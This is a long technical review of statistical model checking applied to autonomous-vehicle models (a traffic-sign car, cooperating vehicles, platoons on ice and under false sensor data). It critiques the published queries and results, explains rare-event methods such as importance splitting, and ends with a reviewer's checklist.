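The printed query can't be the one that produced this result. It requires the delay clock to be *at least* 500 ms at every moment, which is false as soon as the clock starts from 0. Reversing the inequality would not be enough, because images arrive about 700 ms apart, and a clock that runs from one image to the next passes 500 ms even when every sign code is on time. The clock must have stopped when the code was ready, or the query must have checked it only then.

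### Three cooperating vehicles

In the second study of 2018, Kang and colleagues modelled a lead vehicle that reads traffic signs and two followers that should copy its movements. Each follower receives the position and speed of the vehicle ahead by radio. The 50 requirements include stopping all three vehicles within 5 seconds of a stop sign (R14) and handing control to the driver of a vehicle that no longer receives messages (R1 to R3).

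The fault was again in a left turn. R23 and R24 require each follower to end up in the same lane as the vehicle ahead. In the failing run from UPPAAL-SMC, three vehicles drive in one lane along the x-axis until the leader detects a left-turn sign. The first follower turns at x = 184 and the second at x = 157, so after the turn they drive in parallel, 27 units apart. Followers end up in separate lanes like this if they turn at roughly the same time as the vehicle ahead instead of at the same place. The design required a follower to reach the leader's turning point before turning, but the model did not achieve this. Each vehicle's turn looks correct on its own, so finding the fault requires comparing the vehicles' positions.

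Kang and colleagues report this fault inconsistently. They write that both tools refuted R23 and R24, but their table lists both requirements as valid, perhaps because it records results for a corrected model. The matching requirements for right turns, R25 and R26, passed. However, the printed queries for both use the same observer, which, judging by its name, monitors only the second and third vehicles. If Kang and colleagues ran those queries as printed, they did not check statistically whether the first follower turns right in the correct place.

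A larger problem is that several rows in the cooperative study contain exactly the same figures as the traffic-sign study, although the requirements are unrelated. In the traffic-sign study, R32 is the time limit for speeding up, and UPPAAL-SMC left it undecided after 23:03 minutes with 1,167.54 MB of memory and 22.24% processor load. In the cooperative study, R32 forbids a driver to switch back to automatic mode too soon, and it is reported as "valid" with the same three figures. The figures for R31 also match in both tools, as do those from Simulink Design Verifier for R16 and R17. One table probably served as a template for the other, and some old entries were not replaced. The times in these rows are therefore unusable, and the verdicts next to them need to be rechecked.

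R1 to R3 have no threshold, and their reported interval is 0.902 to 1. The lower limit is very close to the 0.9026 that 36 runs without a failure would give, and this closeness supports the same reading of R51.

The checks that no follower overtakes (R12 and R13) treat each vehicle as a point. They require the leader's x-coordinate to be larger than the follower's while both drive straight in the same direction. Two vehicles whose reference points are 10 cm apart would pass even though their bodies overlap.

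### A platoon with wheels that can slip

The Pisa article of 2026 has the most detailed physics of the four studies. Each follower chooses a target acceleration and a target speed from the movement of the vehicle in front:

a_target = a_front + k₁ · (v_front − v)
v_target = v_front + k₂ · (x_front − x − d)

Here x, v and a are position, speed and acceleration, d is the desired distance, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the follower reacts. If the gap is larger than d, the target speed rises above that of the vehicle in front. The controller converts both targets into a wheel torque, up to a set limit.

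The torque moves the car only as far as the tyres grip. The model calculates the slip σ, the relative difference between the speed of the wheel's rim and that of the car, and from it the friction coefficient:

μ = μ₁ · (1 − e^(−μ₂|σ|)) − μ₃|σ|

The three constants depend on the road surface. On dry asphalt (1.28, 23.99 and 0.52), friction peaks at about 1.17 when the slip is 17%. On ice (0.05, 306.39 and 0), friction never exceeds 0.05.

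The leader accelerates at 0.33 m/s² for 30 to 40 seconds, holds its speed for 20 to 30 seconds, slows at 0.25 m/s² for 10 to 20 seconds, and repeats the cycle. Runs differ mainly in these random durations. The followers join one by one at 3, 6 and 9 seconds. At 60 seconds the first follower leaves the platoon, and the second has to close the gap to the leader. The vehicles exchange data instantly and without loss.

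For the leader and the first follower, the collision query is:

`Pr[<=300]([] (not Follower1.LEFT) imply positions[0] > positions[1] + 4)`

The 4 is the car length in metres, which the cooperative study left out. A similar query covers each of the other pairs, and one more covers the whole platoon. Bernardeschi and colleagues ran these checks for all 48 combinations of four road surfaces (dry asphalt, wet cobblestone, snow and ice), three desired distances (10, 15 and 20 m) and four torque limits (100, 200, 300 and 900 Nm).

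| Road, distance, torque limit | Vehicles checked | Runs without a collision | 97% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt, 15 m, 900 Nm | All | 138 of 138 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Ice, 15 m, 300 Nm | All | 459 of 1,271 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Ice, 15 m, 300 Nm | Leader and first follower | 138 of 138 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Ice, 15 m, 300 Nm | Second follower and vehicle ahead | 239 of 244 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Ice, 15 m, 300 Nm | Third follower and vehicle ahead | 450 of 1,264 | 0.33 to 0.39 |

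The two intervals from 0.33 to 0.39 are recalculated from the run counts. The article gives 0.30 to 0.36, but 459 out of 1,271 is 0.361, just outside that range. The correction doesn't change the finding that almost two-thirds of the runs on ice ended in a collision.

On dry asphalt, every combination of distance and torque gave 138 runs without a collision. The statistical settings determine this number, which is the fewest consecutive successes that put the lower limit of a 97% confidence interval at 0.97. The data are therefore still consistent with a collision in up to 3% of five-minute drives.

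On snow, the interval for the whole platoon was 0.96 to 1 with a torque limit of 300 Nm and 0.94 to 1 with a limit of 900 Nm. Bernardeschi and colleagues take this as a sign that high torque causes collisions on poor roads. That is physically plausible, but the intervals overlap, so these two results alone don't establish it.

Checking each pair of vehicles separately showed where the platoon fails on ice. In the run that Bernardeschi and colleagues plot, the second follower reacts slowly and falls far behind. When the first follower leaves, the two remaining followers speed up to catch up with the leader. The second follower slows down as it gets close, and the third runs into it. The perfect score for the leader and the first follower covers only one minute of driving, because that follower then leaves and the condition holds automatically for the remaining four minutes.

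### How far the ice results can be trusted

The collision rate on ice may depend on a questionable formula for tyre force. In the equations and code that Bernardeschi and colleagues published, friction depends on the size of the slip but not on its direction. When a car brakes, its wheels turn more slowly than the car moves, and the tyre force should point backwards. In this formula, the force points forwards unless the μ₃ term outweighs the rest. On ice μ₃ is 0, so the force never points backwards, and a follower can slow down only through losses such as air resistance. If the full model uses the same formula, the formula causes some of the collisions, not the ice.

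The road surface doesn't affect the leader, whose acceleration follows the command after a short lag. With the vehicle dimensions that Bernardeschi and colleagues use in one plot, a follower on ice can accelerate at no more than about 0.25 m/s², so it can't keep up with a leader that accelerates at 0.33 m/s².

They compared the model with an earlier Simulink version of the platoon, with the leaving manoeuvre switched off. For a desired distance of 15 m, the average gaps in the two models differed by at most half a metre. The comparison covered dry and wet asphalt. It included only one of the four surfaces used in the collision checks, dry asphalt, and left out the surface with the most collisions.

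The leader also never brakes harder than 0.25 m/s², which is very gentle, so none of the 48 combinations includes an emergency stop, the obvious danger for cars driving 10 m apart.

### Safe because the platoon fell apart

A platoon can avoid collisions by spreading out, so Bernardeschi and colleagues also checked the distances between vehicles. Their functional queries require the average gap between each pair to stay within 10% of the desired distance from 100 seconds onwards. Only one of the 48 combinations, dry asphalt with 20 m and 900 Nm, passed for all three pairs. With 300 Nm on the same road, the first two pairs passed, but the last met the requirement in only 16% to 21% of runs.

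On ice, a torque limit of 100 Nm prevented collisions at a desired distance of 10 m, but the same limit gave unacceptable distances in every scenario. Even on dry asphalt with a desired distance of 20 m, the gap behind the leader reached 4.3 times the target on average, or about 86 m. The platoon on ice probably avoided collisions because its vehicles were so far apart. Every collision query should therefore have a companion query that checks whether the vehicles still perform their task, such as keeping the desired distance.

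In one set of functional results, none of the 138 runs passed for any pair. The paper's text gives the torque limit as 200 Nm, but the table's caption gives it as 100 Nm. The caption is more likely to be right, because at 200 Nm the average deviation for the first pair was about 5%, within the permitted range.

It is also unclear what the functional query for the first follower measures, since that follower leaves the platoon 40 seconds before the check begins. Because the queries use a rolling average, a gap that swings quickly between 10 m and 30 m could count as a 20 m gap.

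The study uses four collision queries and three distance queries for each of its 48 combinations, which gives 336 intervals. At 97% confidence, about ten of them could miss the true probability, so a single surprising result would need to be repeated.

### A platoon that receives false data

In the other Pisa study, a remote server controls the platoon. Every vehicle reports its position, speed and acceleration over a mobile network, and the server sends back the acceleration each follower should adopt. Message delays in each direction are exponentially distributed with a mean of 33 ms. The lead vehicle uses one of three driving patterns, each with a probability of one third.

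From 30 seconds onwards, the first follower's reports contain a slowly varying error of amplitude A. The errors in position, speed and acceleration agree with each other, which makes them hard to spot. The main query asks whether all gaps stay within 15% of the desired 11 m for the next 10 seconds. In simplified form, it is:

`Pr[<=40]([] (time < 30 || error < 0.15))`

Here `error` is the largest relative deviation among the three gaps. The full query calculates the gaps from the cars' true positions. This is essential because a query that used the reported positions could pass even if the cars collided.

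Bernardeschi and colleagues repeated the query for a range of amplitudes and plotted the results. Very small errors had no effect on the spacing in those 10 seconds, but deviations became more likely as the errors grew. In separate simulations, the outcome also depended on the direction of the error. With A = −0.08, the first follower gradually closed in on the leader and hit it, and the vehicles behind piled up. With A = +0.08, it fell steadily further back without a collision.

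The short bound suits their purpose, which was to find out how much time a detector would have to notice the problem, but it is too short to judge safety. In their formula, the error in the reported position grows by 5A/π metres per second on average. At an amplitude of 0.08, the error reaches 1.3 m after 10 seconds, which is less than the permitted deviation of 1.65 m, but it reaches the full 11 m after just under 90 seconds. A smaller error takes longer to close the gap but may do so eventually, and a 10-second query can't show this.

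The paper gives its results only as curves, without run counts or interval limits, so readers cannot recalculate them. It also warns that if false data is very rare in a model, it may not occur in any simulated run. The experiments avoided this by introducing the error in every run.

Other researchers have applied statistical model checking to motorway lane changes, collision avoidance and a car in a traffic jam, according to the two Pisa papers. At least one of these studies used Petri nets, a different kind of model, so its figures are not directly comparable.

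### What tests might have missed

Each of the two left-turn faults appears only under a particular combination of events, though neither combination is rare. A test plan with one test for each sign would have missed the stop sign in mid-turn, and a plan that tested each vehicle separately would have missed the followers' wrong turning points. A tester who thought of either combination would have found the fault in a single run. Random signs helped because nobody had to think of the combinations in advance. Simulink Design Verifier also found both faults, so they don't prove that statistical checking was necessary.

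Running many simulations has a clearer advantage over test drives when a fault appears only occasionally. On ice, three test drives would almost certainly have included a collision. On snow, the intervals allow a collision in perhaps 2% of drives, and 20 test drives would miss such a fault two times out of three.

None of the four studies reports a comparison with a real vehicle. Kang and colleagues compared their automata for the traffic-sign car with a Simulink model, and Bernardeschi and colleagues did the same for the platoon on different roads. Such comparisons can reveal translation mistakes, but not a wrong assumption about tyres, batteries or brakes that both models share. A real robot was available in principle for the traffic-sign car, and timing a few of its stops would have shown whether it meets the deadline in R34, on which the two models seem to disagree.

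## What a passed query establishes about safety

Suppose Kang and colleagues timed those stops, found that the robot agrees with both models, and ran the query for R34 again with a pass. The result would then support one sentence:

*In this model, with these distributions, the probability that a 60-second run contains no late stop is probably at least 0.95.*

A safety claim about a real vehicle is much broader than a passed query, because it concerns how often a car on real roads does something dangerous. David and colleagues describe their method as validating a given controller "in a given stochastic environment". Because the result covers only that controller and that environment, a passed query does not by itself establish the broader claim.

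| In the verdict | What it covers | What a safety claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| "In this model" | The automata that the engineer drew | Evidence that the software and the car behave the same way |
| "with these distributions" | Signs and delays as the engineer measured or guessed them | Data from the roads where the car will drive |
| "a 60-second run" | One minute from a fixed starting state | A rate per hour, from every state that occurs in use |
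| "no late stop" | One requirement, as encoded in the query | A link between that requirement and accidents |
| "at least 0.95" | Up to one failing run in 20 | A threshold that follows from the harm people will tolerate |
| "probably" | A small risk that the sample was misleading | The same for all the requirements together |

"Probably" is the easiest gap to close. According to UPPAAL, its estimates "may vary across different executions". More runs reduce that variation as much as the engineer wants, but they don't narrow the gaps in the other five rows.

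A query about stopping time does not measure the probability of an accident. A car can stop 100 ms late at an empty crossing without harming anyone, or stop on time and still be too close to the lorry behind it. To estimate that probability, an engineer has to model the other road users and write a query about collisions, as Bernardeschi and colleagues did for their platoon.

### From one minute to one hour

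A threshold of 0.95 sounds strict until one remembers that a run lasts only a minute. If violations occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that a run of length T contains none is

p = e^(−λT), so λ = −ln(p)/T

With p = 0.95 and T = 1/60 of an hour, λ is 3.08. The threshold therefore allows about three late stops an hour, and a car that only just meets it has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting through an hour without one.

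| Probability of a clean minute | Violations per hour | Probability of a clean hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.999 | 0.060 | 94% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0060 | 99.4% |

The controller may be far better than the threshold, but a short test can't show that. After H hours of simulation without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is ln(20)/H, or about 3/H per hour. A threshold test that passes after 140 straight successes has simulated only 2.3 hours of driving, so the true rate could still be 1.3 violations per hour.

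The hourly figure also depends on how often the modelled car meets a stop sign, which is about 510 times an hour. A rate of 3.1 late stops an hour is therefore 0.6% of stops. At that rate, the same controller would be late about once in 16 hours on a real route with ten stop signs an hour. For a requirement with a trigger, the rate per trigger is thus better than the hourly rate for estimating behaviour on the road.

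All of this assumes that every minute carries the same risk, whatever happened before. The car model comes fairly close, since its signs are independent draws and the car keeps returning to the same few modes. A real vehicle can depart from the assumption in several ways:

- If the whole 5% risk comes from starting up, a car that survives the first minute is safe, and its chance of a clean hour stays near 95%.
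- If 5% of cars have weak brakes and always fail, the other 95% have a clean hour every time. The average for one minute is the same, but the remedy is to find the bad cars.
- If the risk grows with time, the conversion is too optimistic. In the platoon that received false data, the position error kept building up, so the first seconds were the safest.
- If violations come in bursts, 3.1 is the hourly rate of bursts. The number of violations may be much higher, because a run fails at its first violation and the query ignores the rest.

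Running the same query with longer time bounds tests the assumption that the failure rate is constant. If it is, a 0.95 probability of no failure in one minute becomes 0.90 for two minutes and 0.60 for ten. A ten-minute result near 0.90 suggests start-up faults or a few bad cars, while one near 0.30 suggests that the risk grows over time. A few hundred ten-minute runs are enough to distinguish these cases.

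### The cost of rare failures

Take, as an illustration, a target of one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A 60-second run may then fail with a probability of at most 1.67 × 10⁻⁹. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineer needs n runs without a single failure, where

(1 − 1.67 × 10⁻⁹)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is about 1.8 billion runs, or 30 million hours of simulated driving. (This puts the whole 5% risk on one side. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval would need 2.2 billion.)

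| Target per hour | Failure-free hours | 60-second runs | Time at 1 ms per run | Time at 20 s per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 180 | 0.2 seconds | 1 hour |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 180,000 | 3 minutes | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 18 million | 5 hours | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1.8 billion | 3 weeks | 1,140 years |

Both speeds are realistic for the traffic-sign car. Its quickest checks took less than a millisecond per run, and the energy check for R42 took about 20 seconds. At the slower speed, a thousand processors would need about 14 months to check one requirement on one version of the software.

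Even then, a controller that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of passing. To pass reliably, a controller has to be much better than the target. One with 10⁻⁸ failures per hour has a 74% chance of passing.

Estimating a rare probability takes more runs than showing that it lies below a limit. *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties* (Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards) recommends about 100/γ runs for an event with probability γ, which here means 60 billion. The margin of error also has to be set relative to γ. With UPPAAL's default ε of 0.05, the tool can stop after 36 runs if none of them fails. The resulting interval for the probability of failure is 0 to about 0.1, which corresponds to between zero and six failures an hour.

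UPPAAL's developers accept this limit. Larsen, Legay and colleagues (2022) write in *Importance Splitting in Uppaal* that statistical model checking in its core form "cannot reliably estimate" rare events, because simulations exercise only a model's most likely behaviour.

### Importance splitting

A dangerous event usually develops in steps. Before two vehicles collide, the gap between them shrinks to 8 m, then to 6 m, and so on. Importance splitting estimates the probability of each step separately and multiplies the results. Physicists used the idea around 1951 to calculate how many neutrons pass through a shield, measuring progress by the depth a neutron reaches.

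In this example with invented numbers, two vehicles should keep 10 m apart, and the engineer wants to know the probability of a collision within 60 seconds.

1. Choose a score that measures progress towards the failure and never goes back during a run. The current gap won't do, because it can grow again, but the smallest gap so far will. Set levels at 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 m.
2. Start 1,000 runs. Stop each one when its gap first falls to 8 m and save its complete state. Suppose 100 runs get there before the 60 seconds are over. Discard the other 900.
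3. Replace the discarded runs with copies of the 100 saved ones, picked at random. Continue all 1,000 from their saved states with new random draws, and count how many reach 6 m.
4. Repeat this for every level.
5. Multiply the shares.

| Smallest gap so far | Runs at the start | Runs that get there | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 6 m | 1,000 | 125 | 0.125 |
| 4 m | 1,000 | 80 | 0.080 |
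| 2 m | 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 0 m (collision) | 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 |

The product is 10⁻⁵, or one collision in 100,000 runs. Plain simulation with the same 5,000 runs would probably have produced no collision.

For the uncertainty, Jegourel and colleagues use the sum of (1 − pₖ)/pₖ over the levels, where pₖ is the share at level k. Here it is 45.5. With N runs per level, the 95% interval goes from

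γ / (1 + 1.96 · √(45.5/N)) to γ / (1 − 1.96 · √(45.5/N))

which is 0.7 to 1.7 collisions per 100,000 runs. Plain simulation would need about 2.2 million runs to be equally precise. The formula treats the levels as independent, but copies of one saved run share a past, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

The result depends heavily on the choice of levels. If the engineer had used two levels with a share of about 0.003 each, the same formula would give no upper limit. The method works best with many levels that are equally hard to reach. An adaptive version finds such levels by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring runs in each round and setting the next level at the lowest score among them. It slightly overestimates the probability, which is safer than underestimating it when the event is a failure.

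Jegourel and colleagues tested the fixed-level version on a repair system whose exact failure probability they could calculate (1.18 × 10⁻⁷). Each analysis used 11 levels of 1,000 runs. The levels were uneven, with the share of runs reaching the next level ranging from 73% down to 2%. The average of 100 analyses was 1.34 × 10⁻⁷, a good result for so few runs, but the standard deviation of a single analysis was 0.81 × 10⁻⁷, more than two-thirds of the true value. A single estimate could therefore be well off, so it is safer to repeat the whole analysis several times.

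### What splitting requires of the modeller

The score has to separate dangerous runs from ordinary ones. For R34, a good score compares the time the car still needs to stop with the time it has left, and records the worst value so far. This is better than using the time since the stop sign, which passes 20 and 40 units in every normal stop too.

A saved state must contain everything that affects the rest of the run: locations, clocks, wheel speeds, the observer's state and the time remaining. Each copy also needs its own new random draws, or all the copies will continue identically. If the outcome depends mostly on a braking coefficient that the model draws once at the start, a thousand copies of one run provide little more information than a single copy.

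These demands have limited the technique to specialists. In *Automated compositional importance splitting*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2019) identify the score and its levels as the obstacle for non-experts and aim to derive both automatically. Dengler (2025) cautions that splitting is still not a ready-made solution for every model whose delays are not memoryless, because a poor score can make moving from one level to the next a rare event itself. UPPAAL's models belong to this class because their delays are uniform.

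UPPAAL's public releases don't appear to include the technique. In their 2022 paper, Larsen and colleagues investigate how to add it, but UPPAAL's published grammar has no query for it, and the changelog doesn't mention it up to July 2025.

*Importance Sampling for Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jegourel, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a related prototype inside UPPAAL-SMC that instead changes the random draws so that the rare event happens often, then corrects for the change. In the paper's introductory example, an automaton waits for a uniform delay between 0 and 1,000,000 units. It can choose location A only in the last unit, and then only with a probability of one half, so the true probability of reaching A is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. Splitting would work poorly here because the outcome depends on a single draw, with no intermediate steps.

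The prototype first explores the model exhaustively and marks the dead ends, states from which the goal cannot be reached. The simulator then draws only delays and edges that avoid them. In the example, every run waits until the last unit and goes to A. The tool counts each run as 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ of a success instead of a whole one, so one run gives the exact answer.

Jegourel and colleagues compared the variance of the two methods on models of races and job scheduling after one second of computing. The prototype's variance was 2.7 million times smaller for the rarest event, which had a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but almost no smaller for some less rare events. The prototype's exhaustive exploration brings back state explosion and can't handle wheel speeds or energy that follow differential equations. Its two commands, `Reach` and `Rare`, are also missing from the published grammar.

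An engineer can still use the standard tool to estimate failures from a known rare cause by forcing that cause into every run. Suppose long glare occurs in one run in 10,000, and 2% of runs fail when it is forced. The estimated probability of a failure involving long glare is then 0.0001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per run. All other failures need a separate estimate, and plain simulation still takes very many runs to provide one if those failures are rare.

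### Reusing runs across scenarios

The computing effort described above covers a single set of surroundings. A vehicle meets straight roads, junctions and roundabouts in many different orders, and an ordinary check starts again for each one. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulate each piece of road separately and use the stored runs to calculate the result for a whole route.

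It isn't enough to multiply the success rates of the pieces. One of their specifications forbids more than one near-stop, so a car that has already slowed once on the straight road has no allowance left at the junction. Their method therefore carries forward the state of a monitor, which plays the same part as an observer automaton. In this invented example, the monitor counts near-stops:

| Near-stops on this piece | Straight road | Junction |
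|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| One | 25% | 30% |
| Two or more (failure) | 5% | 10% |

A car that leaves the straight road with no near-stop passes the junction with a probability of 0.9. A car that has already had one passes only if it has none at the junction, with a probability of 0.6. The probability for the whole route is

0.70 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.78

Multiplying the two success rates, 0.95 and 0.90, would give 0.855, which is too optimistic.

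The speeds at the join also have to match. If cars usually leave the straight road fast, but most of the stored junction runs began slowly, those runs don't represent the traffic entering the junction. The method weights each junction run by how common its starting state is among cars leaving the straight road, divided by how common it is among the stored junction runs. A run counts three times if its starting speed is three times as common among cars leaving the straight road as among the stored runs. The method estimates both frequencies by smoothing the simulated data (kernel density estimation), which works only if a few variables describe the state.

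The method assumes that the controller's next action depends only on the current state, and that the states at the end of one piece overlap with those at the start of the next. Weighting cannot make up for a starting state that is missing from the stored runs. For example, if every stop-sign run began with the car driving straight, the stored runs would contain no case of the car meeting a stop sign in mid-turn, and the calculation would miss the fault in R16.

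Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller in the MetaDrive simulator, not a model in UPPAAL. They ran 28 checks, using four kinds of road, seven routes and four specifications.

| Test | Direct simulation | Stored pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in 15 minutes | 20 to 2,347 | 14.6 times as many on average |
| Mean deviation after 15 minutes per check | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Mean deviation when the four pieces share one 15-minute budget | 0.039 | 0.038 |

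The last row shows that the two methods are about equally good when given equal computing time for a single route. The saving therefore comes from running the pieces in parallel and reusing them for the next route.

Each deviation in the table measures the distance from the same method's result with 1,000 runs, so it shows how quickly an estimate settles but not whether it settles on the right value. With 1,000 runs, the two methods differed by about 0.04 on average and 0.116 at most. For the two safety specifications on fixed sequences of road, the method with stored pieces gave a higher probability of success in nine of ten checks, by about four percentage points on average. The ten checks share runs, so they aren't independent. Even so, the direction of the difference matters, because overstating the probability of success makes the vehicle look safer than it is. Pomalapally and colleagues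 attribute the largest gap to poor overlap where the pieces join and recommend varied starting conditions.

Errors of this size rule the method out for a target such as 10⁻⁷ per hour. It suits an earlier stage, when developers want quick feedback on many routes and an error of a few percentage points doesn't matter.

### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

If the failure probability is 0.01 in the model but 0.03 in reality, a million runs will estimate the model's 0.01 more precisely but will not bring the estimate closer to 0.03.

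A distribution can be wrong at its edge, where errors matter most. The braking automaton stops after a uniform delay of 40 to 60 units, so it can't miss a deadline of 60. If real stopping times followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation (50 and 5.8 units), 4.2% of stops would miss it. An engineer who compared only the mean and standard deviation with measurements would see no difference. Every run passes because the invariant x ≤ 60 makes the requirement an assumption of the model.

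The probability distribution of some behaviour is unknown. How hard the car in front will brake depends on its driver, but UPPAAL-SMC needs a distribution for it, so the result is an average over a guessed distribution. Calculating the lowest and highest probability over everything the driver might do avoids the guess but can be just as unhelpful, because the answer may be that the system could either work or fail with high probability, as Jegourel and colleagues note in the importance-sampling paper. For worst-case questions, an exhaustive check or a game of the kind that UPPAAL Stratego solves is the better tool.

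The real failure rate is at least the rate of failures from hazards the engineer left out of the model. Suppose that once in 100,000 minutes the car meets something the model doesn't contain, such as a police officer directing traffic, and mishandles it one time in ten. That alone causes 10⁻⁶ failures a minute, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is 600 times the target of 10⁻⁷ an hour. The 1.8 billion perfect runs would not lower this figure, because they simulate only what the model contains.

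Simplified perception has the same effect on the traffic-sign car, whose model never misreads a sign. If the real camera never detected one stop sign in 1,000, the car would drive past a stop sign about once every two hours in the model's traffic, however well the controller reacted to the codes it received. Such a miss wouldn't violate R34 as Kang and colleagues worded it, because the deadline starts when the vehicle "detects a stop sign".

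The software on the vehicle may also differ from the automata. Kang and colleagues built the controller's automata by hand, and a verdict on them does not cover the program on the robot or its processor. An engineer can get some evidence about the robot's software by replaying the same sign sequences on it, recording the events with their times, and checking the recordings against the limits in the observers.

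Real tests are far less precise than simulations. If the engineer times 300 stops and none is late, the failure rate per stop is below 1% with 95% confidence. This can expose a badly wrong braking model, but it can't support a claim of one failure in a billion. Such a claim about the vehicle depends on the model's structure being right well beyond what anyone has measured.

The engineer can still find out which errors matter by varying each doubtful value over its plausible range, for example 20% either way for the braking deceleration and 0 to 1% for missed signs, and repeating the query at the extremes. If the verdict changes, the engineer should measure that value. The report should give the worst result as well as the result for the preferred values.

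### What the method is good for

Defenders of the method can accept all these limits, because most of its value comes from its modest requirements. David and colleagues stress that it needs only a model that can run and a property to check on each run.

Statistical model checking finds common faults early, perhaps before anyone has built the vehicle. A fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 99.4% chance of showing up in a batch of 100. The failing run can then go to the designers as a concrete case, as happened with R16. In *Randomized reachability analysis in UPPAAL*, Kiviriga, Larsen and Nyman (2022) describe a related technique that searches for violations at random without estimating their probability. They recommend using it to find bugs early and leaving exhaustive verification, which takes more computation, to the very end. A batch of 100 runs will probably miss rare faults, since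 a fault that appears in one run in a million has a 0.01% chance of showing up.

Comparisons between designs can also hold despite errors in the model. Suppose controller A stops late in 2% of runs and controller B in 6%. A mistake in the battery model probably affects both alike. But the ranking can reverse if a mistake affects one design more than the other. For example, a controller that brakes late and hard may do best on a dry road and worst on ice. The engineer should therefore repeat the comparison under several road conditions and sets of assumptions. If A does better every time, it is a sound choice even if none of the probabilities are right.

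The strongest part of the defence is that a model's assumptions are written down. Because Kang and colleagues published the weights of their sign generator, any reader can see that one sign in ten is a stop sign and that the camera never misreads one. The platoon study's published equations likewise revealed its questionable tyre formula. The result of a test drive depends just as much on weather, route and traffic, but the test report may not record them all.

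These are good reasons to use the method during development. A safety case that uses a passed query also needs other evidence, such as exhaustive checks of the mode logic, tests of the recogniser, and measurements on the vehicle.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use the questions below to check any reported verdict. The first three check whether the verdict is about the requirement, so they come before the rest. The right-hand column answers all the questions for the published pass for R34, where "open" means that the published results don't settle the question.

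| Question | R34 as published |
|---|---|
| Does the query measure what the requirement says, from the right moment and up to the right bound? | Doubtful. The observer's name suggests that it times only the braking |
| How often does the trigger occur in the runs? | Open, although the sign weights imply eight or nine stop signs per run |
| Does the query fail when someone plants a fault, such as brakes at half strength? | Open |
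| How many runs were there, how many passed, and with which settings? | 95% confidence, but no run count |
| How many other requirements and earlier attempts belong to the same study? | 50 other requirements. Earlier attempts are open |
| What rate per hour or per event does the threshold allow? | About three late stops an hour, or 0.6% of stops |
| Does the result hold for longer runs and other starting states? | Open |
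| Where do the distributions come from? | Kang and colleagues chose the sign weights without road data |
| Which hazards does the model leave out? | Misread signs, among others |
| What connects the model to the software and the vehicle? | Side-by-side simulations, in which a stop took 2.06 s against a limit of 1.2 s |
| Does the verdict survive plausible changes to the uncertain values? | Open |
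| Could an exhaustive check settle the requirement, at least for a simpler model? | Simulink Design Verifier reached no verdict in 50 minutes. A simpler model might work |
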